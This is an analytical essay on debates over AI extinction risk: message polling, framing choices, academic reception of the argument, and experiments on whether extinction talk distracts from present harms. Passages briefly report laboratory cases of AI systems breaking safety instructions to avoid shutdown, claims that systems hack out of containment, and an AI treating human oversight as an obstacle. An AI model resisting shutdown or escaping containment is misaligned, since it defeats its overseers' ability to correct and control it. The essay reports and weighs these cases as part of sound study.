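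Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. They also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot.

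The poll is reasonable evidence about the relative appeal of these 18 messages, but it forced people to rank them, and a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuades. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. Respondents said what would move them to act, but nobody checked whether they acted. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics, which is a poor sign for a campaign built on the winning theme. The poll also came before the extinction warnings of 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

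All four authors work for organisations with an interest in public communication or policy. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a communications agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community, "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". Their result is unwelcome to their own side, which makes it somewhat more credible, but their purpose is to find out how to mobilise people.

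### Choosing a frame for its effect

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also help against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against larger dangers. They concede that this "spillover" may not happen, because politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots or the industry might portray the campaign as a moral panic.

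Every description of a risk emphasizes something, so a frame does not by itself make a claim less neutral, but the reason for choosing it can. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call AI safety a kind of engineering partly because most of the papers they read were about engineering problems, a reason anyone can check. But a campaigner who emphasizes children because that message polled well has chosen the frame without first asking how much danger children are in. Kasirzadeh combines the two kinds of reason when she says that a broad frame fits the research and makes coalitions easier to build.

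Trippenbach and colleagues go further by proposing to use a known error in how people judge risk. People tend to think an event is common if they can easily recall an example. The authors say that the teenager's death leads people to believe such cases are more common than they may be, and recommend stories like it for raising concern about AI "regardless of how common they may be". A minister who then saw public alarm about chatbots might take it for a spontaneous judgement of how dangerous chatbots are, when the people who organised it mainly wanted it to lead to rules on catastrophic risk.

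In their defence, the harms are real, the authors published their plan openly, and campaigners for other causes do much the same. The plan also reverses the distraction claim, because advocates would use present harms to get action on extinction. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments on a separate question, whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms. A campaign could remove much of the objection by telling its supporters its other aims.

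### One finding in three frames

The United Nations panel mentioned earlier reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. A writer could present that finding in any of these ways without inventing a result:

| Frame | How a writer might put it | What a reader is likely to ask for | What the frame assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "AI systems have begun to resist being switched off, as researchers who fear human extinction predicted." | A halt to more capable systems until someone can show how to control them, and a treaty to enforce it | The behaviour will persist or get worse as systems become more capable |
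| Product safety | "Some AI systems fail a basic shutdown test." | Repairs before sale, compulsory testing, incident reports and compensation for harm | Developers can find the fault and fix it |
| Concentration of power | "A handful of companies largely decide for themselves whether to release systems that have evaded shutdown in tests." | Outside inspectors, protection for whistleblowers, competition law and a public say in what companies build | Who makes the decision matters at least as much as how often the fault occurs |

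The laboratory cases do not establish any of the assumptions in the last column. Researchers could test the first by repeating the experiment on more capable models, and the second by seeing whether a repair still works under new conditions. The third is partly a judgement about who ought to hold power, so no shutdown test could settle it.

Stix and Maas's proposal works well for some of these requests, such as independent testing before release, which all three readers could support, each for a different reason. It works less well for the open release of models, where readers worried about extinction and readers worried about concentrated power may want opposite rules, a conflict Richards and colleagues described. A government writing a law on open models has to choose between those rules, even if the readers postpone the argument.

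Even the original sentence frames the finding, because "to avoid being shut down" attributes a purpose to the systems. To judge the finding before hearing anyone's framing of it, an official would need to know how often the behavior occurred, what instructions the systems had received, and whether they had simply put finishing a task ahead of the instruction to stop.

### Between superintelligence and the status quo

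Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people need not choose between expecting superintelligence to remake the world and defending things as they are. In November they announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and explained its outlook with a chart. Its axes show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits.

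Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI chief executives take the technology seriously but neglect the bottlenecks. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because these critics treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They contrast this group with people who regard existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They want society to manage AI's risks with many defences, of which aligning the models is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected.

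This position develops Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also counted electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word did not mean unimportant. They objected to the treatment of AI as a separate species in both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

The chart supports Bristow and colleagues' point that views on AI don't fall into two camps. But Kapoor and colleagues go beyond reframing the debate by predicting that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where progress is rapid, and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan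 to repeat the tests regularly with improved models, which is wise because such results can go out of date within months.

Someone who fears extinction could accept everything Kapoor and colleagues say about clinical trials and still disagree with them. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI because hospitals and companies have to adopt it first, but a system that escaped control would not need anyone to adopt it. To answer this objection, Kapoor and colleagues would have to show that bottlenecks also restrain a system that is working against people, or that resilience would be enough to contain it.

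### Disagreements that new words don't remove

Some disputes do look like a matter of framing. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, complains that advocates' science-fiction scenarios mainly express fear and don't point to realistic changes in policy. Yet he agrees with the advocates that AI systems could plausibly hack their way out of the environments meant to contain them, and says this is already happening.

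The linguist Emily Bender disagrees more fundamentally, because she objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping chess programs, translation software and text generators under one name is part of the marketing. If she is right, "AI risk" is a misleading subject, and broadening it would not help. *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) also rejects what it calls an "untenable middle ground", where people acknowledge the harm these systems do but leave room for responsible use. Bender and Muldowney therefore object to "responsible AI", the term under which others hope to unite the two communities, because it assumes that such use is possible.

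People who are most worried about extinction have the opposite complaint, that a broad frame dilutes the warning. According to Bristow and colleagues, they fear that dealing only with today's harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They are right that the frame affects what people demand. A reader who thinks of AI as a new kind of aircraft will ask for certification, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it at all. If the risk is small, certification may be enough, but if Irving's 50% is about right, a campaign that won only excellent product standards would have failed.

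In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a more modest position than the view that the dispute is mainly about framing. They found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and they recommend joint work on these problems without trying to reconcile the two communities' philosophies. They also warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which both groups attend the same conferences, divide up the topics and never discuss their disagreements. A broad label such as "responsible AI" could easily encourage this.

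Bristow and colleagues suggest adversarial collaborations, in which opponents jointly identify the assumptions that divide them and test them where they can. Such a project could start by asking researchers from both communities the same precisely worded questions about what future systems will be able to do and whether people could control them. If their answers converged once everyone used the same definitions, that would mean much of the dispute had been about vocabulary. If large differences remained, the groups would need evidence about AI systems, and a broader framing would only make their disagreement harder for policymakers to see.

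## Whether academic reception was slow or hostile

The adversarial collaborations that Bristow and colleagues propose would need opponents who read one another's work and can discuss it civilly. Some advocates of the extinction argument think academics have done neither, because they ignored the argument for years and ridiculed the people who made it. Reception was slow if academics took up the argument later than the evidence justified, and hostile if they attacked its proponents or tried to keep their work out of journals. Academics could have ignored the argument politely or attacked it immediately, so evidence of slowness isn't evidence of hostility.

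### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote an article for MIT Technology Review headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* got its main data on the arrival of human-level AI from opinion surveys, and responded with his own survey, which asked fellows of the AAAI, a learned society for AI researchers, when they expected superintelligence. Of those who replied, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

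The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the poll could not support the headline because Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted one of the best-known people worried about AI as someone who saw no threat. By the same logic, Dafoe and Russell wrote, people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change that are more than 25 years away. Bostrom also thought that the experts he surveyed had given too little weight to late dates.

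They were right that the poll didn't measure how risky experts thought superintelligence was, since it asked when they expected it to arrive. The same answers could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. But their own counter-evidence was weaker than it looked. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, so the combined figure doesn't show how many respondents feared one.

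Dafoe and Russell also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Rutherford was too confident, but one case doesn't show how often experts who doubt a technology turn out to be wrong.

On 2 November Etzioni apologised for quoting the insult and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had already written to Bostrom, who accepted the apology. Dafoe and Russell had been harsh too, calling one of Etzioni's arguments "nonsense" and suggesting that he had designed the question to get the answer he wanted.

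The episode is some evidence of hostility in 2016, since at least one senior researcher held Bostrom in contempt and Etzioni chose to publish the remark. It is also some evidence that AI researchers disapproved of such hostility, since the researcher would only make the remark anonymously, the magazine published a full reply from the other side, and Etzioni publicly withdrew the insult.

### Pinker and Alexander

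Ten years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker had a longer quarrel with a better-known advocate. Pinker had doubted the extinction argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussion of the subject "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. He said the people who worried about it had "a bad epistemic habit" of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another.

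Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI system exterminates humanity in one of the two endings. On 20 September 2026 he posted on X challenging Pinker to a public debate, saying Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous".

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a debate, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, apologised for any inadvertent offence, and denied ever calling him names. He still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. Alexander had more specifically accused Pinker of claiming, or helping others to spread the claim, that people fear AI because they are male, that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional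 lifestyles", and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but said that truth had not been his purpose. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and watch him squirm. He then answered Pinker's arguments at length, "out of obligation".

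Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is a good defence against the charge that he insulted Alexander by name, but a weaker one for his 2023 remarks, which were about how a whole community thinks. Still, academics routinely criticise a group's reasoning, and Pinker gave reasons. Remarks about the group's sex or lifestyle would be different, because neither bears on whether AI is dangerous. To judge fairly the accusation that he made such remarks, a reader would have to separate what Pinker wrote himself from what he passed on.

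Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), where he notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) highlights Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points" and his use of "depraved" to describe concern about the suffering of machines. Robbins also observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Their agreement has limits, since by Robbins's own account Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.

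The exchange shows that a prominent professor could ridicule the argument in public, and that its defenders could reply just as rudely. It is weak evidence of how universities or journals treat people who study the risk. Neither man is an AI researcher, they were writing in a magazine and on a blog, and neither seems to have had trouble finding an audience.

### Attacks in research papers

Research papers are a better guide to how academics usually behave. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers were everything the field's two main conferences had published since 2018. The safety papers came from an earlier review of the field and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

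A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field's positions, and separately on how much it combined the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines the two fields | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
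| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Only 32 papers, fewer than 1% of the total, were confrontational. Of these, 26 came from AI ethics and six from AI safety, or 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers. Ethics papers were thus more than four times as likely to be confrontational.

The true number of hostile papers may be lower still. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but their scoring can't easily distinguish that from ordinary disagreement. A courteous paper that examined the extinction argument closely and rejected it would score high on engagement and low on combination, so it would end up in the same row as a paper accusing its opponents of bad faith. One of their examples is a paper arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is an ordinary objection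 that people who fear extinction ought to welcome.

The model's scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check. The study also covers only formal papers, so it misses the social media posts Alexander complained about, where insults are easier to publish.

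Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety were far more likely to leave the other field out of their papers than to attack it. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field.

### How separate the two communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured this silence another way, by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with the 102,329 papers that conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics published between 2020 and 2025, though two of the conferences did not have their 2025 proceedings ready. From these, they selected their 6,442 papers using a list of keywords and then a language model. They linked researchers who had written a paper together and dropped anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

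The share of collaborations that stay within the community is 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Both figures are lower than the overall 83.1% because a collaboration between the two communities counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. This calculation works only if every collaboration is one of those three kinds, which excludes the mixed researchers, whose papers matched keywords from both fields. The 83.1% therefore seems to describe the people who work on only one of the two subjects. Their separation is real, because random pairing would have kept only about half of their collaborations within one community.

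Other measures in the study show a smaller gap. Within five co-authorship links, a safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were assigned at random. Roytburg and Miller also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, since the top 1% of researchers lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from how the researchers are connected overall, not from the dispute between the fields.

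Separation, like disengagement, doesn't necessarily mean hostility. The network also pools six years of papers, so it can't show whether the two groups were becoming more or less separate.

### Slow compared with what?

Academics accepted research on making AI systems reliable much sooner than they accepted the claim that such systems might cause human extinction. In the same conference data, papers purely on safety made up 2.8% of everything the twelve conferences published, and papers purely on ethics 2.9%, so by the early 2020s AI safety had about as much space at these conferences as AI ethics. But fewer than 20 of the 383 safety papers in the 2025 review discussed existential risk directly.

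Whether the academic reception was slow depends on the starting date. Dafoe and Russell point out that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all raised long-term risks from AI, and that in 1960 Norbert Wiener clearly stated the problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. Wiener's essay appeared in *Science*, which published its best-known paper on extreme risks from AI 64 years later, in 2024. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and less than two years later *Nature* said in an editorial that the danger could not be ruled out. The 2024 *Science* paper appeared about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which is quick for an academic journal.

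None of these starting points is obviously right. Wiener had no machine to test, so a journal that waited for evidence before returning to the subject was not necessarily negligent. The complaint is fairer for the years after 2014, when a detailed argument existed but few academics outside a handful of institutes examined it.

### What the journals printed

In 2016, *Nature* published an editorial responding to the "Luddite award", an annual joke prize from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. The foundation had given the award to a loose group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and accused them of "feverish hand-wringing about a looming artificial intelligence apocalypse". According to Symons, in *Artificial concerns?*, the editorial was a scathing defence of what *Nature*'s editors called "legitimate concerns". Ethical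 Psychology's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016) reprints the central passage, in which the editors say that machines might improve themselves beyond human control, and that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted".

They then turned to "more immediate risks", such as mass surveillance and permanent unemployment. The journal's 2023 editorial, which Price and Connelly attacked, also put present harms first. But it treated extinction as a distraction that people should stop discussing, whereas the 2016 editorial had treated it as a possibility that nobody should dismiss. The editors may have been reacting to who was talking. In 2016 they were defending scientists against a lobby that wanted nobody to worry about AI at all, and in 2023 they were resisting executives who seemed to want people to worry only about extinction. Two unsigned editorials seven years apart are too few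 to show that the journal had become more hostile.

*Nature* also published people who took the danger seriously. In *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, Davies (2016) warned that a superintelligent AI would be hard to control once built, and proposed funding a project to make sure the first one was friendly. Around the same time, the computing profession's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, published *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a viewpoint article on how researchers should respond to the public warnings.

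"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a consensus paper published in *Science* in 2024, has Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its authors. It sets out what a group of experts agree on rather than reporting an experiment. An earlier version, "Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress", did not have the word "extreme" in its title. In a passage quoted in *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, it warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and that this could lead to "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

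Medical journals have published both sides. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that predictions of distant disaster do the public a disservice, according to the University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*. Jecker added that technology leaders shouldn't lead the debate because they lack training in ethics and have a conflict of interest. On the other side, Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, complained that medicine had paid far less attention to AGI than to the faults of current systems, and examined how AGI might threaten human survival. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* (2024) framed the subject as "catastrophic risks" to public health and drew on Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential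 catastrophe at about one in six. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) described how an AI system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and destroy humanity out of indifference.

### Did milder words help?

Some of these authors may have got past editors by writing about "extreme risk" or "loss of control" instead of extinction, though the cases fit that explanation only loosely.

| Year | Publication | Prominent wording | Position on extinction by AI |
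|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Nature* editorial | Machines "beyond our control" | Can't be ruled out, but other risks are more immediate |
| 2023 | *Nature* editorial | "Doomsday" | People should stop talking about it |
| 2024 | *Science* paper | "Extreme AI risks" | A possible result of losing control, in the earlier version |
| 2024 | Jecker and colleagues | "Existential risk" | Talk of it draws attention from present harms |
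| 2024 | *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* | "Catastrophic risks" | Cites Ord on existential catastrophe |
| 2025 | *Extinction of the human species* | "Extinction" | A possible result of losing control |
| 2025 | Armitage | "Threat to public health" | AGI could threaten human survival |

Most of the sympathetic pieces put a milder phrase first. But at least one journal accepted a paper with "extinction" in the title, so journals had no general ban on the word. It also appeared in the text of the paper that became the *Science* article.

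Seven published texts can't show much more than that, mainly because nobody can see which papers the journals rejected. Suppose that authors submitted 90 papers on "extreme risk" and 10 on "extinction", and that journals accepted a tenth of each. Readers would then see nine papers on "extreme risk" and one on "extinction", and might suspect a prejudice against the word "extinction" when the editors had none. Readers could just as easily miss a real prejudice if earlier rejections had taught authors to avoid the word.

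"Extreme risk" is also a broader category than extinction. It includes large cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, so a paper on extreme risk can make its case with less evidence. An editor who accepted that paper but rejected one on extinction might have been responding to the strength of the claim rather than the wording.

An experiment could distinguish slow reception from hostile reception. Researchers could send reviewers the same manuscript under one of two titles. They would need roughly 300 reviewers for each title to have a good chance of detecting a fall in favourable reviews from 30% to 20%. Such a study would be large but possible, and it would answer the question better than collecting more examples.

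### Why academics may have held back

The simplest explanation is that before capable models existed, scientists who wanted to work on the extinction argument had little to study beyond thought experiments. Prospect's *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality*, a sponsored article, described most traditional AI researchers as reluctant to speculate about human-level AI, because existing techniques seemed a long way from it and nobody knew what insight would close the gap. The answers to Etzioni's poll are consistent with this explanation, as is the growth of research on deception and shutdown once there were models to test. However, philanthropic grants grew over the same years, so the timing alone can't show whether evidence or money drew researchers in.

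Advocates also put much of their work in preprints and blog posts instead of submitting it to journals, so the delay was partly their own doing. They might answer that there is little point in submitting a paper to reviewers who will ridicule it. Records of submissions and rejections could show whether advocates began avoiding journals before or after journals rejected their work, but journals seldom release these records.

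Reputation probably played some part. In Price's reputation trap, an individual scientist loses standing by taking up a disreputable subject. The article in Prospect raises the possibility of collective damage: speculation about superintelligence, which often sounds like science fiction, might discredit the wider effort to develop AI responsibly. A researcher who believed that would have a reason to keep quiet about extinction, and to wish that others would too, however likely extinction was. This explanation is hard to test because people rarely admit to such motives.

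Politics explains the current reception of these arguments better than their earlier reception. In their 2020 research agenda, ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger predicted that the subject would become politicised. That seems to have happened by September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of extinction. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks, though he concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

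Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected Coxon's forecast but objected to what he called attempts to assassinate Coxon's character, including false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. This hostility was real, but it came mostly from outside universities and too late to explain why academics showed so little interest in 2014 or 2016.

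Academics may also have found the argument unconvincing. In his first letter, Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. He therefore thought it was a mistake to picture intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. Alexander replied that each generation of models had been more intelligent than the last in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the models best at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. Psychologists have found a similar general factor in people and rats.

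Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 got the trophy sum right, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

Alexander has been much closer to right than his opponents about the growth of AI's abilities, and doubts about it that were reasonable in 2016 no longer are. But the extinction argument also needs capable systems to have harmful goals and to resist correction, and better scores in mathematics don't establish either. Pinker's point about experiments also still holds in a weaker form. A very intelligent system might have to wait for slow experiments to learn some things about the physical world, which would give people more time to notice a problem. An academic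 who held back for reasons like these was not being hostile and may have been right to wait, but these reasons don't excuse comparing an opponent to Donald Trump.

### Sceptics face the same complaint

People who accept the extinction argument sometimes point out that its critics have been no more rigorous than its defenders. Swoboda and colleagues had to reconstruct the critics' reasoning from interviews and opinion pieces before they could assess it. Etzioni relied on a single survey question that didn't mention danger. Pinker has made his case in a popular book, a magazine and social media posts. Cowen told the argument's defenders to give up outlets like these in favour of peer-reviewed papers with formal models.

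The research papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined support the complaint. In 163 of them, the authors engaged with the other field or combined its ideas with their own. About 55 of these dealt with how to think about catastrophe and whether it was the right way to frame the subject. Yet when a language model recorded the 163 papers' positions on each risk and remedy they discussed, only 17 of 1,254 entries were outright rejections. Roughly a quarter accepted a risk or remedy with conditions, and most of the rest endorsed it. These papers therefore offer policymakers few candidates for a thorough academic refutation of the extinction argument.

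Sceptics can fairly answer that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes the extraordinary claim, and that scientists don't usually write papers against ideas they find implausible. That is a good reason for a chemist to ignore the subject, but a poor one for telling governments that they can safely ignore it. Someone who gives governments that advice could assign a probability to each of Carlsmith's six premises, with reasons, and say what observation would raise it. Pinker is right that a figure like one in three can make a guess look more precise than it is. But calling a scenario preposterous is also a judgement about its probability, and without a number nobody can check how well that judgement holds up as the evidence comes in.

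## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

People who say that talk of extinction is a distraction differ on who is being distracted. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate an absurd use of the public's attention. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, thought it drew attention away from the problem regulators needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said it diverted money as well as lawmakers' attention.

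Talk of extinction could make the public worry less about present harms, or lead journalists to cover them less, funders to spend less on them, or lawmakers to neglect them. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others. The effect on the public seems the least plausible at first sight, because worry isn't limited in the way that time and money are. Someone who becomes more afraid of extinction can still be just as afraid of losing a job. But a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition.

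People who call talk of extinction a distraction also assume that the risk deserves less attention than it gets. If the risk is serious, moving some attention to it from smaller problems makes sense. Evidence that attention has moved therefore doesn't settle whether it should have.

### Three experiments on the public

The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

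Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for each topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

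- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The February experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised this might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in May and used all three measures in June. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested.

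| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
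| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. In February, the increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Concern about present harms mostly stayed level or rose, and its clearest change was an increase in February, the opposite of what distraction would cause.

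The only result that supports the distraction claim is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms in May. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the June figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. If five headlines do reduce concern about present harms, the effect is probably very small.

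In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about equally. That is odd if they took the existential statements literally, since extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. Perhaps people don't use rating scales to compare the size of disasters.

The experiments tested a single brief exposure and measured what people said immediately afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports effects only on ratings. By 2024 most participants had probably already heard the warnings of 2023. If a year of such talk had reduced their concern about present harms, it would have reduced the control group's too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

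A more basic limit is that the control group read nothing, so the extinction headlines didn't replace other stories. Critics complain that stories about extinction displace stories about bias. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would come closer to testing that. The article's title is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

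### Searches and followers

Around the end of 2023, someone who worked in AI governance argued on an effective altruism forum, citing several indicators of attention, that extinction had not so far taken attention from present harms. The writer admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, but included figures that didn't fit the conclusion.

One analysis tracked Google searches for 14 topics connected with present harms, including the names of researchers and organisations. It compared the months after extinction became big news in spring 2023 with the period between the launch of ChatGPT and that spring. Searches rose for 11 of the 14 topics. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations (a unit based on how much each figure normally varies), for "AI ethics" by 1.0 and for algorithmic bias by 0.5. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons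 fell by 0.5.

These rises may only mean that people were searching more for AI in general, so the writer used a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. When interest in extinction went up by one standard deviation, interest in Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, but interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The writer named copyright as the only harm that might have lost attention, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, and its margin of error excluded zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which the writer conceded was unrealistic.

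Critics of the extinction argument also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster while extinction was in the news, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. However, people may have followed them for their arguments against the doomsday warnings, without becoming more interested in problems such as biased algorithms.

### Jobs and human control in the 2026 polls

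September 2026 was a tougher test, because warnings about AI were hard to avoid. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). If talk of extinction crowds out other worries, concern about jobs should have been low.

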